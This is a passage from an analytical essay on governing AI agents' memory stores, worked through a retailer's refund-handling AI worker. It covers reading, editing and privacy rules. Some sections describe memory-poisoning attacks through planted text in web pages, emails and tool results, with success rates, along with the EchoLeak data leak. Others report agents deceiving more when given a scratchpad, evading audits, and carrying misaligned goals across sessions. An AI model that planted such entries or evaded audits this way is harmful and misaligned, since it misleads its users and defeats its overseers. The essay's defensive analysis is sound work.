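Most flags are false alarms because harmful entries are rare. Out of 1,000 entries like those in MPBench, about 41 would be harmful. The best general model would catch 16 of them and also flag 96 harmless ones, so about one flag in seven would be right. About one in five of the trained detector's flags would be right.

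The trained detector also relied on information about what the agent was doing at the time. When Pan and colleagues removed that information and left only the task and the entries, the detector's score for ranking harmful entries above harmless ones fell from 0.61 to 0.47 on AgentPoison and from 0.24 to 0.14 on MPBench. A manager who reads the store without seeing what the agent is doing is in much the same position. However, these benchmarks use entries planted by attackers, so the results may not carry over to entries like (b), which the worker wrote in good faith.

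Screening can still be worth doing. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on deliberately misaligned agents. A bad goal carried over to a later session in 71% of runs without screening, and in 34% when a model read each note before it was stored.

Reading is more useful for explaining something that has already happened. An investigator looking into the toaster refund on day 34 has only one decision to explain and can read the entries the worker had loaded at the time. Entry (b) is an obvious candidate, and the investigator could test it by running the same request several times without it, which is how Pan and colleagues produced their labels. If nobody recorded which entries were loaded, the investigator has to guess which ones to test.

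Sometimes a note includes a reason, such as "refunded because the toaster was faulty". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite research showing that the reasoning a model writes down can differ from the process that produced its answer. Saving the reasoning doesn't make it more reliable. But the worker will read the stored reason again, so even a false explanation of one refund can contribute to its decision to give another.

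### What inspection does to the record

If people judge the worker by its notes, the notes may stop being a good guide to its behaviour. Tallam argues that the parts of an agent that people watch most closely become "performance surfaces", while the changes that matter move to parts that are harder to see. This can happen without the agent intending it. Suppose the retailer keeps adjusting the worker's instructions until its notes pass review. Instructions that make the worker write blander notes will pass as easily as instructions that make it handle refunds better.

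Tallam argues this but didn't test it. DeChant has a related worry that an agent with memory could learn when safety audits take place or what they cover, and so evade them. DeChant also cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to do something illegal in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning as when it didn't. That suggests room to write can help a model deceive, but it doesn't show that a model writes its stored notes less honestly when people inspect them. An employer can reduce the risk with little effort by judging the worker on the refunds it makes and using the notes only as leads.

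A colleague who expects the manager to read the AI worker's memory will tell the worker less, so it will have less information about the job. Frazier and Joseph warn that without clear rules, an agent's memory could become a "permanent surveillance file".

The fourth step of the argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. Someone responsible for the worker should be able to read its memory, check the logs and rerun decisions. But the memory is incomplete, sometimes wrong, and a poor basis for prediction, so reading a particular entry may not be useful enough to justify exposing the person it describes.

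### Confidences and monitoring at work

Personal details get into memory easily. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports an experiment in which users made a passing remark about anxiety, numbers or forms while chatting about something else, such as a dinner menu or setting up a television. Four of the five models tested mentioned the remark in at least 99% of the notes they wrote afterwards, and the fifth did so in 78%. When users hadn't made the remark, such mentions appeared in at most 5% of notes. Someone who mentions anxiety while discussing dinner probably doesn't expect it to be recorded.

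Entry (c) reached the store in a similar way. The customer had a reason to tell the returns desk about her diabetes, but not to tell the analyst who studies customer ratings or a supervisor who lives on her street. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes a related problem it calls cross-service leakage, in which an agent infers someone's health from a calendar entry and passes it to an unrelated tool. It also points out that agents may record inferences about mood and stress, which most people would find harder to notice or correct than a wrong address.

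Colleagues face a different risk, because the employer who reads the AI worker's memory also has power over their jobs. An employee might tell the AI worker that she is behind on her cases because her father is ill. If her manager can browse the memory, he can use a tool meant for handling refunds to monitor staff. New America lists employee consent among the concerns about workplace agents, but consent is a weak protection here because employees who have been told to use the AI worker can hardly refuse.

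European human rights law already limits this kind of reading. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), an employer had recorded an engineer's messages on an account he had opened to answer customers, including private messages to his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use of the account. The European Court of Human Rights held that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. They should have examined, among other things, whether the employer had warned him in advance, what reason it had for the monitoring, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The Court also held that reading the content of messages needs a stronger justification than tracking their flow.

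The judgment concerned messages between people, and courts may have to work out how it applies to notes that software makes from a conversation. But its distinction between flow and content suits a memory store. A supervisor could see that the AI worker saved eleven entries about staff last week, when it saved them and from which channel, without seeing what they say. New York State requires less of private employers, who must give new staff written notice if they monitor email, telephone calls or internet use. Under either approach, a retailer that wants to read what its staff tell the AI worker should say so before they start talking to it.

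Health information has extra protection under European and British data protection law, and a person may also have a legal right to see or erase what an organisation holds about them. New America stresses that the law also requires organisations to use personal data only for specific and clearly defined purposes. This requirement is difficult to apply to agents, which are built to combine information from different places as a task requires, but easier to apply to a human reader. The retailer holds (c) to deal with one late return, and reading it out of curiosity about how the worker is getting on would be a different purpose.

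### Teams and the vendor

Eight of the 12 developers interviewed by Zhang and colleagues sorted an agent's memory into personal, project and session levels without being asked to choose from a list. A retailer could similarly let the refunds team share the company rules, keep each employee's preferences with that employee, and give the warehouse a separate memory. New America complains that the common standard for connecting agents to other software lacks such intermediate permissions and tends to offer either sweeping access or none.

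Anyone who can talk to the worker may be able to read its memory by asking, even if they can't open the file. A warehouse employee who can't open the refunds store could still ask why a certain customer's return was late. New America describes EchoLeak, in which a prompt hidden in an email could lead an agent to reveal private information from earlier conversations. The access rule therefore has to cover what the software loads for each person who uses the worker, as well as who can open the store. If the software doesn't load the diabetes entry for a warehouse query, the worker can't disclose it in the answer.

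The vendor's position is different because it may run the machines. New America explains that an agent needs the plain text to summarise it or act on it, so encryption doesn't protect the text while the agent is using it. The contract and the vendor's internal controls then largely determine what its staff may look at. DeChant warns that companies could use the agents they sell or rent to collect commercially valuable information about their customers. For the retailer, that might include which suppliers send it faulty kettles.

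Vendors also have legitimate reasons to read the memory, because they investigate faults and misuse. DeChant, in arguing about control, also assumes that some outside authority can check how a system is being used. But an engineer fixing a fault in how entries are fetched seldom needs to know that a customer has diabetes. The engineer could work from a copy with the names and health details removed, or ask the retailer to open the particular entry.

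### Reading everything, or reading for a cause

An employer could have somebody read every entry, or allow reading only for a stated reason, such as a complaint or an unexplained refund. Under the second arrangement, the person asking would write down what happened and which entries seem relevant, and a colleague outside the dispute would approve the request.

One strong argument for reading everything is that some harm never produces a complaint. Customers who receive refunds they aren't owed don't complain, so entry (b) could cost the retailer money for a year without giving anyone a reason to look. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method for tracing harm back to suspicious entries, but it works only after someone has observed the harm, and the paper acknowledges that it may miss harmful events nobody detects. The paper also warns against monitoring so aggressive that it erases unusual but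 harmless memories.

Automatic screening is a possible compromise, in which software scans every entry and a person opens only those it flags. Based on the MPBench figures, about six in seven of the entries the person opened would be harmless. Reading those is tolerable when they are about refund policy, but much less so when they are about people's illnesses.

This suggests separating entries that tell the worker how to behave from entries about particular people. The first kind, such as (a) and (b), reveal little about anyone, and the refunds manager should read all of them regularly. The second kind should stay closed until there is a cause to read them. Some entries will belong to both groups. A note saying "this customer exaggerates, refuse her next claim" is both an instruction and a remark about a person, and the manager should see it with the customer's name hidden.

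Entry (c) belongs among the closed entries. If the customer complains that the retailer refused her late return, the employee handling the complaint has a reason to open the entry. Even then, "late return accepted for medical reasons" would usually be enough, and the word "diabetes" could stay hidden. Someone reading the whole store to find out why the worker has become generous would learn her diagnosis from this entry, but nothing useful about the worker. An auditor checking whether the worker treats ill customers unfairly would need many entries like (c), but not the customers' names.

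Entry (d) is different because it is an instruction, though it names a manager. If the refunds manager had read the memory regularly, he or she would have found the entry in March, noticed that it rested on a single phone call, and asked the regional manager to confirm it. The retailer might then have avoided refusing refunds on an order the regional manager now denies giving. Once the customers bring their claim, there is plainly a cause to read (d), and the retailer's lawyers will need it along with its provenance and any record of the call, since the worker could have misheard or shortened what the caller said. The regional manager should be able to read it too, because others may use it against him. It would be sensible to record his account of the call first, so that the worker's version doesn't influence what he remembers.

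## Editing by employers, users and outsiders

After the regional manager has given his account of the phone call, the refunds manager may want to change entry (d) to match it. This is technically easy, because anyone with the right access to Anthropic's agent platform can open an entry and edit its text. Anthropic suggests doing so to correct bad memories or to fill a store before the agent starts work. But the same command that corrects a wrong delivery date can also change the record of what the regional manager said.

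### The employer's grounds for editing

The retailer can argue that it owns the system, is responsible for the refunds, and must be able to correct mistakes. DeChant goes further, saying users should have "complete control" over an agent's memories. Users might delete an episode to protect a trade secret, or give every agent the same memories so that they all behave predictably. They might also add episodes the agent never experienced, as examples to follow or as warnings. DeChant doesn't discuss employers whose interests conflict with those of the people the agent serves, and none of the retailer's arguments covers that case.

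Ownership determines who may move, copy or switch off the memory store, but it doesn't entitle the owner to alter past entries in (d). Similarly, a shop owns its accident book but isn't entitled to alter last month's entries. In both cases, other people can rely on the record only if the owner leaves past entries alone.

Responsibility is a better argument, since the retailer can't fairly answer for work it has no power to change. But answering for work includes being able to show how it was done. If the retailer rewrites (d) to say that the regional manager merely asked staff to "check" kettle refunds, it can no longer give an honest answer to the customers it refused. The retailer is also responsible for keeping customers safe. Suppose the AI worker has noted that several cracked kettles leaked boiling water and that customers should stop using them. The retailer may remove this warning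 if its safety team finds it is false, or replace it with a clearer one, but it may not remove the warning to reduce the number of claims.

The need to correct mistakes justifies only edits that make the memory more accurate. It justifies rewording (b), which draws the wrong lesson from customer ratings, but not hiding an instruction that somebody really gave. Once customers have brought a claim, hiding the instruction could also mean destroying evidence.

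These arguments don't justify letting the employer use memory to override the vendor's safety rules. Microsoft's design guide *Secure agentic AI systems* advises builders to prevent memory from overriding safety controls or system instructions. Suppose a control stops the worker from giving customers' addresses to callers, and a manager writes a memory entry saying that couriers may have them. The manager may have a good reason, but should ask for a change to the control itself, because if an entry could switch the control off, anyone who planted one could do the same.

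### Four edits that look alike

Each of the following edits changes or adds a few words, and an editing screen would show them all in the same way.

| Edit | In the refund example | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a fact | Adding to (b) that customers who got refunds had simpler complaints | Evidence that the new version is more accurate |
| Changing a rule | Extending the 30 days in (a) to 45 | Authority to set the rule |
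| Rewriting a record of the past | Changing "refuse refunds" in (d) to "check refunds" | Hardly anything; a correction belongs beside the original |
| Inserting an experience that never occurred | Adding a story about a customer who broke a kettle and blamed the supplier | A clear label saying that someone invented it |

Correcting a fact is the least controversial kind of edit, and some evidence suggests it works. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. When the experimenters edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less. The analyst could similarly add the missing explanation to (b). Also adding "so be generous" would turn an observation into an instruction. That could change the worker's conduct across many cases, which raises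 the question of whether it is a form of retraining.

A rule is different because evidence can't show it to be false. The refunds manager can extend the period to 45 days simply by deciding to, but that doesn't mean the worker was wrong to refuse a refund on day 40 last month. Lin and colleagues note that a former policy can be relevant to an audit of past decisions but unfit to guide current ones. The edit to (a) therefore needs a start date, and somebody should keep the old wording.

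Entry (d) is useful as evidence only if nobody has altered it. Even an honest correction can damage the record, because the worker may have misheard the call, but the regional manager may also misremember it. The retailer can add a second entry, with its own date and author, saying that the manager denies giving the instruction. If the phone log shows that the call took place on 4 March, not 3 March, the retailer should add that beside the original too.

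Invented experiences are harder to judge, because people also learn from made-up cases, and DeChant's warning episodes could be useful. They become a problem when the worker can't tell them from real ones. It might tell a customer that other people have broken their kettles and lied about it, or an auditor might count the story as a real refund dispute. Such stories can also change what the worker does, as the invented histories in Shao and colleagues' tests did.

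Attackers also plant invented experiences in agents' memories. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested outside text containing a fabricated record of a past success, laid out like the agent's own experience. One agent stored the false record in 32% of attempts and another in 73%. An employer that plants unlabelled stories in its own worker's memory is doing the same thing. DeChant wants to stop agents from editing their memories so that the memories stay accurate, and that reason also counts against people adding unlabelled inventions.

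### What users and colleagues may change

A customer knows her own address and whether she prefers email to the phone, so she should be able to correct the worker's record of both, and of her illness if the worker has recorded the wrong one. A warehouse employee can reasonably add that deliveries from one depot are running late, but shouldn't rewrite a colleague's account of her own working hours. In each case, the person may change what they know at first hand or have the right to decide.

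Microsoft recommends telling users when the software creates a memory and letting them view, edit and delete entries. When several people share an AI worker, it isn't safe to give each of them those controls over the whole memory. Ding and colleagues point out that a single write to shared memory can affect people who had no part in it. Model errors about whom an entry concerns add to the problem. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests for misuse of remembered preferences, includes cases in which an agent wrongly applies one person's valid preference to other people or to a shared decision. *GateMem* (2026) tested agents that serve several people with different roles from one memory, and found that current designs "remain brittle" even when they do well on ordinary tests of recall.

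Two entries will eventually conflict. The *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an order of precedence for a voice assistant, in which the user's current request overrides a stored preference, and a stated preference overrides one the software has inferred. This suits an assistant with one user, whose latest request is normally the best evidence of what they want. At the refunds desk, the latest request often comes from a customer asking for a refund on day 40. If the latest request always took precedence, (a) would have no effect.

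Suresh Kumar, Ba and Pan (2026), in *MemArchitect*, propose a formula that takes the source into account. When two entries conflict, the software would keep the one with the higher score:

score = authority of the source × recency

They list this as planned work and haven't tested it. At the refunds desk, it could let a new assistant's remark replace the refunds manager's rule. Suppose the manager has an authority of 0.9 and the assistant 0.5, and recency falls from 1 for a fresh entry to 0.5 after some months. The manager's rule, now months old, scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the assistant's remark from this morning replaces it with a score of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Company rules are often old, and their age is no reason to stop following them.

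A safer rule would compare authority first and use recency only between entries of equal authority. Company rules would then override a colleague's working habits, and both would override anything the worker had inferred. A customer's preference would still decide how the retailer contacts her, because no company rule covers that. If a customer has a good reason for returning something on day 40, the worker can ask a manager for an exception, which should apply only to that return. If two supervisors of equal rank disagree about a standing practice, the worker should ask the manager instead of following whichever spoke last.

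The Qwen assistant has two further protections that an employer could copy. Checks prevent a delayed background update from overwriting a newer correction, and the software can't automatically restore a preference the user has rejected. Without similar protections, the analyst could correct (b) in the afternoon and find that an overnight summary had brought back the old version.

### How outsiders get text into the memory

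All of this assumes that the retailer knows who is writing to the AI worker's memory. An outsider with no access to the memory can still influence it, because the AI worker reads emails, web pages and documents and saves some of what it finds. Security researchers call doing this deliberately *memory poisoning*.

*SAFE-Mem* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to summarise a review of password managers. A hidden line on the review page claims that her team has approved one of them, and the assistant saves the approval as her preference. Three weeks later it recommends that product for the whole team. The page was a valid source for what the review said, but not for what Alice's team had decided.

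The mistake is easy to make because a model receives its employer's instructions and the web page as one continuous text, without a firm boundary between them. Dash and colleagues identify four ways that text can enter memory: the agent obeys an explicit request to remember something, the agent follows a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful, software summarises a long session, or the agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only the first requires text that looks like a command; a plausible statement can be enough for the others. Usually nothing checks the new entry before it is stored, and a later session loads it alongside the agent's genuine memories.

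Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases that Pan and colleagues later used for their detectors, and ran it on two agents using the same model. OpenClaw, which saves more cautiously, stored the planted text in 34% of cases on average, while HERMES stored it in 67%. Once stored, the text affected a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES was more vulnerable partly because it loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw has to search for it. Saving freely and loading memory automatically help an agent learn from its work, but they also make it easier to poison.

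In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems using the same model. They planted text in one tool result in the first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks such as banking and travel booking. When they hadn't tuned the text to the system, some form of it entered memory in 61% to 99% of runs, and the agent later carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 15% to 46% of runs. After another model had refined the text by trial and error, the agent did so in 30% to 71% of runs.

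Poisoned entries also multiplied, because an agent that acted on one might save a note about what it had done. That note became a second entry that served the attacker's aim and looked like a precedent. Such notes appeared in between 18% and 40% of the later sessions in which the software fetched untuned planted text. An employer that removed only the original entry would miss them.

A well-filled memory gives some protection because planted text has to compete with everything else stored there. When Yang and colleagues added about 50 harmless conversations before the attacks, the attacks stopped working on one system, Letta, but still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs on another, Memora.

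These were laboratory attacks, but companies have tried the same thing on the public. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that it had reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant promotional text in AI assistants' memories. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including finance and health. Many of the links sat behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. All the attempts involved real businesses rather than criminal hackers, and ready-made tools for planting such text were freely available. Microsoft didn't measure how many attempts succeeded, and success varied between assistants and over time.

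For the retailer, this means more people might want to edit the memory. A kettle supplier, for example, would benefit from an entry saying that its products rarely break.

### Restricting who can write

The simplest defence is to check an entry before storing it. Microsoft's design guide recommends confirming that whoever asks for the write has permission and that the user intended it. The software should block passwords and payment details altogether, and save facts about health or religion only if the user has stated them explicitly. Lin and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that makes memory software, put the core requirement as a condition that every entry *m* must meet:

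the source of *m* is known, and that source had permission to write *m* at the time

The software has to check for itself whether the source of an entry had permission to write it, since an entry can include a false claim that it was approved. If a supplier writes in an email that the retailer has stopped refunding kettles, the source is known but has no permission to set refund rules. The worker could store the statement as something the supplier said. SAFE-Mem does this by giving each claim only the authority of its source. An authorised colleague can still add a false entry, because the check covers only permission to write.

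Filters that look for suspicious wording are less reliable. Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed for attacks within a single session, which caught between 23% and 68% of the planted texts. The best one caught 84% of those with explicit commands or similar signals, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. Checking provenance helps because it doesn't depend on wording, but it can exclude too much. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which heavier penalties for untrusted sources restored accuracy in some conditions but could shut out legitimate evidence. For example, a customer is an untrusted source on company policy but may be the first to notice that the kettles crack.

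Read-only stores give stronger protection to entries that the worker never needs to change. Anthropic's platform lets the agent read and write a store by default, and according to the documentation, untrusted text could then lead the agent to save malicious entries that later sessions would trust. If the employer makes a store read-only, the file system rejects any attempt to write to it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a read-only store for the whole organisation alongside writable ones for individual users. The retailer could put (a) in a read-only store, the worker's own notes such as (b) in a separate store, and customers' details such as (c) in stores that the software opens only for the customer concerned.

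Microsoft advises enforcing this separation with access controls rather than instructions to the model, which planted text might override. A read-only store only prevents changes to the wording of (a), but the worker can still save a note elsewhere saying that the limit is now £500. The retailer therefore also needs the order of precedence so that (a) prevails.

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so defences also need to be judged by how they handle harmless material. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences on long conversations that contained no attacks. None caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few points. One defence used a model to screen each retrieved memory. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and an auditor who checked 50 of the withheld memories found reason for suspicion in only two.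 The model was given each short entry without the question or the conversation the entry came from. Another defence, a provenance check, never blocked anything, because the software treated every line of the conversations as coming from the user. The result therefore doesn't show how much such a check would interfere with the work of an agent that receives emails from suppliers and strangers.

### Leaving the entry and limiting its use

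Many of the edits considered so far aim to stop the worker from acting on an entry. The software can often do this without changing the entry's text. *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for testing memory systems, separates rules about what to store from rules about what to show the agent, so it can withhold an entry from the agent without deleting it.

Keeping the entry can work better than deleting it. In *HabitusMem* (2026), a preference the user has withdrawn stays in memory with the status "retracted", so the agent can recognise it when it comes up again in other words and avoid using it. If the refunds manager deletes (b), the worker still has the same customer ratings and may draw the same conclusion next month. A retracted entry with the analyst's explanation would give it a reason to avoid that conclusion.

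Liu and Ding tested this kind of control in *What to Admit and How to Present* (October 2026). They distinguish *admission*, whether a memory enters the context for a particular question, from *presentation*, how it is worded and arranged in the prompt. Suppose an assistant remembers that a user has owned bitcoin since 2013. That helps the assistant decide how much to explain when the user asks how to buy some, but it isn't evidence that bitcoin would be a good investment, and it is irrelevant to a question about writing a CV.

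In both designs, a model examines the question and the fetched memories and describes each memory, for example as a verified fact or a user's opinion. Fixed code then determines what to admit and for what use. One design handles whole entries, while the other first splits them, so that "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" becomes a preference and a separate claim about batteries. Neither design changes the stored text.

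They tested the designs on 1,200 questions from MemSyco-Bench. The table shows how often the answers failed, according to a model acting as judge.

| Task | All fetched memories loaded | Whole entries judged | Entries split first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a factual question despite the user's opinion | 45.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Keeping a preference within its scope | 33.3% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
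| Following evidence that contradicts a memory | 91.7% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| Using a preference that does apply | 14.7% | 22.3% | 20.0% |
| All four together | 46.2% | 39.5% | 37.4% |

Overall, failures fell by 6.7 points when the software judged whole entries and by 8.8 points when it split them first. The improvement was largest on factual questions. Results on the last task got worse because the designs sometimes withheld memories that the agent should have used. The splitting design missed both targets that Liu and Ding had set before the test, which were an overall improvement of at least 10 points and a loss of no more than 3 points of accuracy on any task.

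The poor results on contradictory evidence matter most for an employer. Nearly all the answers followed the memory whatever the prompt said about how to use it, and none did when no memory was loaded. Liu and Ding found no reliable difference when they changed only the headings above the admitted memories. In a separate test, each memory carried a score for how much it should influence the answer, but the agent still let memories intrude on unrelated subjects in 42.5% of cases. Leaving out the low-scoring memories, with nothing else changed, reduced this to 25.0%. Labels can still be useful, as Zhan and colleagues found, but it is safer to keep an entry known to be wrong out of the context than to load it with a caution.

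This suits (d) well. The retailer can leave the worker's note unchanged, record beside it that the regional manager disputes it, and stop loading it when customers ask for refunds on cracked kettles. An investigator can still read the note. The retailer would also have to withhold any summary made from the note, or the worker might go on refusing refunds.

A manager who is not allowed to edit the kettle safety warning could still prevent the AI worker from using it by setting the software never to load it, and the text in the store would look unchanged. Changes to the loading rules therefore need the same restrictions as changes to the entries, including a named author and a date.

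## Whether a memory edit can count as retraining

A named author and a date show who changed the worker's memory and when, but not whether the worker still behaves as it did when the retailer last tested it. A vendor that retrains a model normally repeats its safety tests before releasing it. A manager who adds "so be generous" to the note about customer ratings probably runs no tests, although the edit could affect every refund the worker handles.

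The argument for treating the two cases more alike is short:

1. Organisations review a retrained model because the dispositions they tested may no longer hold.
2. Some memory edits change tested dispositions by a comparable amount.
3. Those edits therefore need comparable review.

This argument is about review, so it can succeed even if "retraining" is the wrong word. The second premise rests on experiments like the one by Shao and colleagues, in which a coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests once it had its own saved strategies in context. Microsoft's design guide similarly describes memory as a "configuration layer" that can influence which tools an agent picks, what it refuses and how it reasons.

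Only some memory edits, probably a small share, can count as retraining. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a changed memory is not evidence that an agent has learned anything, because the software may never fetch the new entry or the agent may misuse it. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of single entries. Their agent did household tasks in a text-based simulation and wrote lessons from the decisions that had mattered most. The researchers then replayed each of those decisions with and without the lesson and compared the probabilities the model gave to each type of action. Most of the 2,785 lessons hardly changed the probabilities, but a few changed them a lot.

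The direction of the change was also hard to predict. Some lessons from successes made the successful action less likely, and some lessons from failures made the mistake more likely. But the replay covers only the decision that produced the lesson, and Liang and colleagues found harm in tasks that had little in common with the original one.

### Objections to the argument

One objection to counting a memory edit as retraining is that memory acts only when the software fetches it, while the weights take part in every answer. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) treats this as the basic difference between the two. But a sentence at the top of Claude Code's notes index is present in every conversation, just as the weights are. So a reviewer needs to know when an entry loads as well as what it contains. Moving entry (b) to the top of the index could need more review than rewording it and leaving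 it further down.

People can also read an entry, which they can't do with weights. That makes review easier, since a reviewer who sees "so be generous" knows to test borderline refunds. Testing is still necessary because, as Liang and colleagues found, a note's wording is a poor predictor of its effects.

Anyone can remove a memory entry, but this doesn't set memory edits apart from retraining, because both can be reversed. An employer that restores the whole store, including every summary, gives the model exactly the input it had before. A vendor can undo retraining just as exactly by going back to a saved copy of the old weights, and nobody thinks having that copy excuses the vendor from testing the new version. Neither kind of reversal recovers a refund that the AI worker has already paid.

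The most serious objection to counting a memory edit as retraining is that the edit doesn't change the model that reads the memory. In Tallam's words, a change to an agent's self-description "alters the instruction", while a change to its weights "alters the interpreter of the instruction". A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can also refuse one written into its memory, and Tallam thinks this training still usually overrides simple text instructions. Retraining, by contrast, might remove the tendency to refuse.

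This objection defeats the claim that a memory edit and retraining are the same kind of event. It doesn't show that memory edits are safe, since the interpreter was also unchanged in the experiments where refusals fell. Retraining makes the vendor's tests of the model out of date for every customer. A memory edit leaves those tests valid, but it may invalidate the retailer's tests of its own AI worker, which is the model together with its memory. Reviewing a memory edit is therefore mainly the employer's job, and the review concerns one worker, or the few that share a memory store.

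### Text as a temporary change of weights

Text and weights are also less distinct mathematically than they seem. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that adding text to a model's context has the same effect on its output as a particular small change to its weights.

Language models process text in a series of blocks. In each block, an attention layer first brings in information from the rest of the context, and a small network then transforms the result. Call the first set of weights in that network W. Let *a* be the attention layer's output for the word it is processing when some piece of text is absent, and let δ be the amount by which the text's presence changes that output. The equivalent change of weights is

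ΔW = (W δ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is *a* written as a row of numbers and ‖a‖² is its squared length. To see that this works, apply the changed weights to *a*:

(W + ΔW) a = W a + W δ = W (a + δ)

The right-hand side is what the unchanged weights produce when the text is present. With single numbers in place of lists, suppose W is 2, *a* is 3 and the text raises the attention output to 4.5, so δ is 1.5. With the text, the network computes 2 × 4.5 = 9. The formula gives ΔW = 2 × 1.5 × 3 / 9 = 1, and without the text the changed weight gives (2 + 1) × 3 = 9.

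The formula requires only that *a* isn't zero. Many other changes to W would give the same output, but this one is the smallest. It has a very simple form, called rank one, which engineers already use to edit single facts in a model. This version covers one block, and Dherin and colleagues extend it to a full stack of blocks, where the text also corresponds to a change in some of the constants the network adds.

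They checked the extended version on a ten-layer model trained for linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line relationship to examples. The model's outputs with the text matched its outputs with the changed weights to about one part in a million. When they instead trained the weights on the same examples in the ordinary way, the error fell in much the same way and the weights moved in a similar direction.

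However, the model never carries out the equivalent weight change, so W is still 2 after the text is removed. The change also depends on the word the model is processing, so in general no single fixed change of weights reproduces the text's effect exactly. Dherin and colleagues could approximate one by averaging over as many as 100 sample inputs, but they did this on a one-layer model doing regression. None of their experiments involved refusals or any other disposition of a large language model.

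The theorem also applies to any text. A customer's "hello" corresponds to a change of weights just as much as a memory entry does, so the equivalence can't show which edits need review. It does remove one reason for exempting all of them, the idea that text and weights must influence a model by entirely different means. In practice, the entry differs from the greeting because the software will load it again in later sessions.

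### Training an agent by rewriting its notes

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times. Software gives each answer a score *r* and compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

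The method then adjusts the weights to favour answers with a positive advantage. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) keeps the repeated attempts and the scores but leaves the weights alone. Instead, the model summarises its attempts at a question, works out why some succeeded and others failed, and writes a short lesson. It then adds, deletes or modifies a lesson in a library, or leaves the library as it is. On the next round, it answers with the library in its context.

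The team gave DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which could also run code, 100 mathematics problems with five attempts at each, and went through the set three times. Its average score rose from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 AIME. The learning cost about $18. When the model wrote the same number of lessons without practising first, its scores fell slightly, to 67.3% and 79.8%. So the improvement came from choosing the lessons by their results, and not from the extra text alone.

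The Youtu-Agent Team emphasises that these scores beat those of smaller models whose weights other researchers had trained for $10,000 or more, but the DeepSeek model was much better to begin with. On the 2025 problems, training the weights raised one 32-billion-parameter model's score from 23.1% to between 33.3% and 59.8%, depending on the method. Rewriting the lessons raised the score of another model of that size from 19.5% to 25.4%. On web-searching questions, a third model's success at the first attempt fell from 27.5% to 25.5%. Optimising text can achieve some of what training does, but it achieved much less in these tests, which measured ability rather than dispositions.

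Even so, this is the best case for calling a memory edit retraining. The refunds manager also adds, deletes, modifies and keeps entries. Suppose the manager rewrites the worker's notes, watches the customer ratings, keeps the rewrites that raise them and repeats the process. This differs from training only in where the result is stored, and it would favour entry (b) for the same reason that the worker wrote it. Correcting one delivery date is nothing like this, so the word "retraining" fits a repeated process of choosing text for its effect on behaviour better than it fits any single edit.

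### Five layers and a score

Tallam avoids choosing between "memory" and "training" by ranking the parts of an agent that can change in five layers. The first is pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities, and the second is post-training alignment, which shapes its values and refusals. The third is the self-narrative, a written description of the agent's role and character. The fourth is memory, and the fifth is any change to the weights caused by the agent's own activity during use.

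Each layer gets four numbers between 0 and 1: how often it changes (μ), how easily people can observe it (o), how easily they can reverse a change (r), and how strongly it affects what comes after (c). They combine into a score for how hard the layer is to govern:

governance load = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

The 0.05 stops the score from becoming infinite when nobody can observe a layer at all.

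| | Pretraining | Post-training alignment | Self-narrative | Memory | Weight changes in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of change (μ) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Observability (o) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Reversibility (r) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Later effect (c) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Governance load | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

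The result for memory is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60 = 0.61. This is well above the result for the original training and not far below the result for weight changes during use, which seems to support treating memory edits like retraining.

But Tallam chose the inputs to illustrate the formula and didn't measure them. Memory also scores high largely because it changes often. Leaving out μ gives a rough load for a single change, which is 0.87 for memory and 4.5 for weight changes made during use. On these numbers, one change to the weights is about five times as hard to govern as one change to the memory. The formula therefore better supports watching the total effect of many memory edits than reviewing each one as if it were retraining.

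The employer can also alter the inputs. If the retailer keeps its worker's memory in plain text, records every version and traces every summary, it might reasonably rate both observability and reversibility at 0.90. The load would then be 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.06, which is a tenth of the original score even though the formula is the same and the memory is just as busy.

### Four tests on four edits

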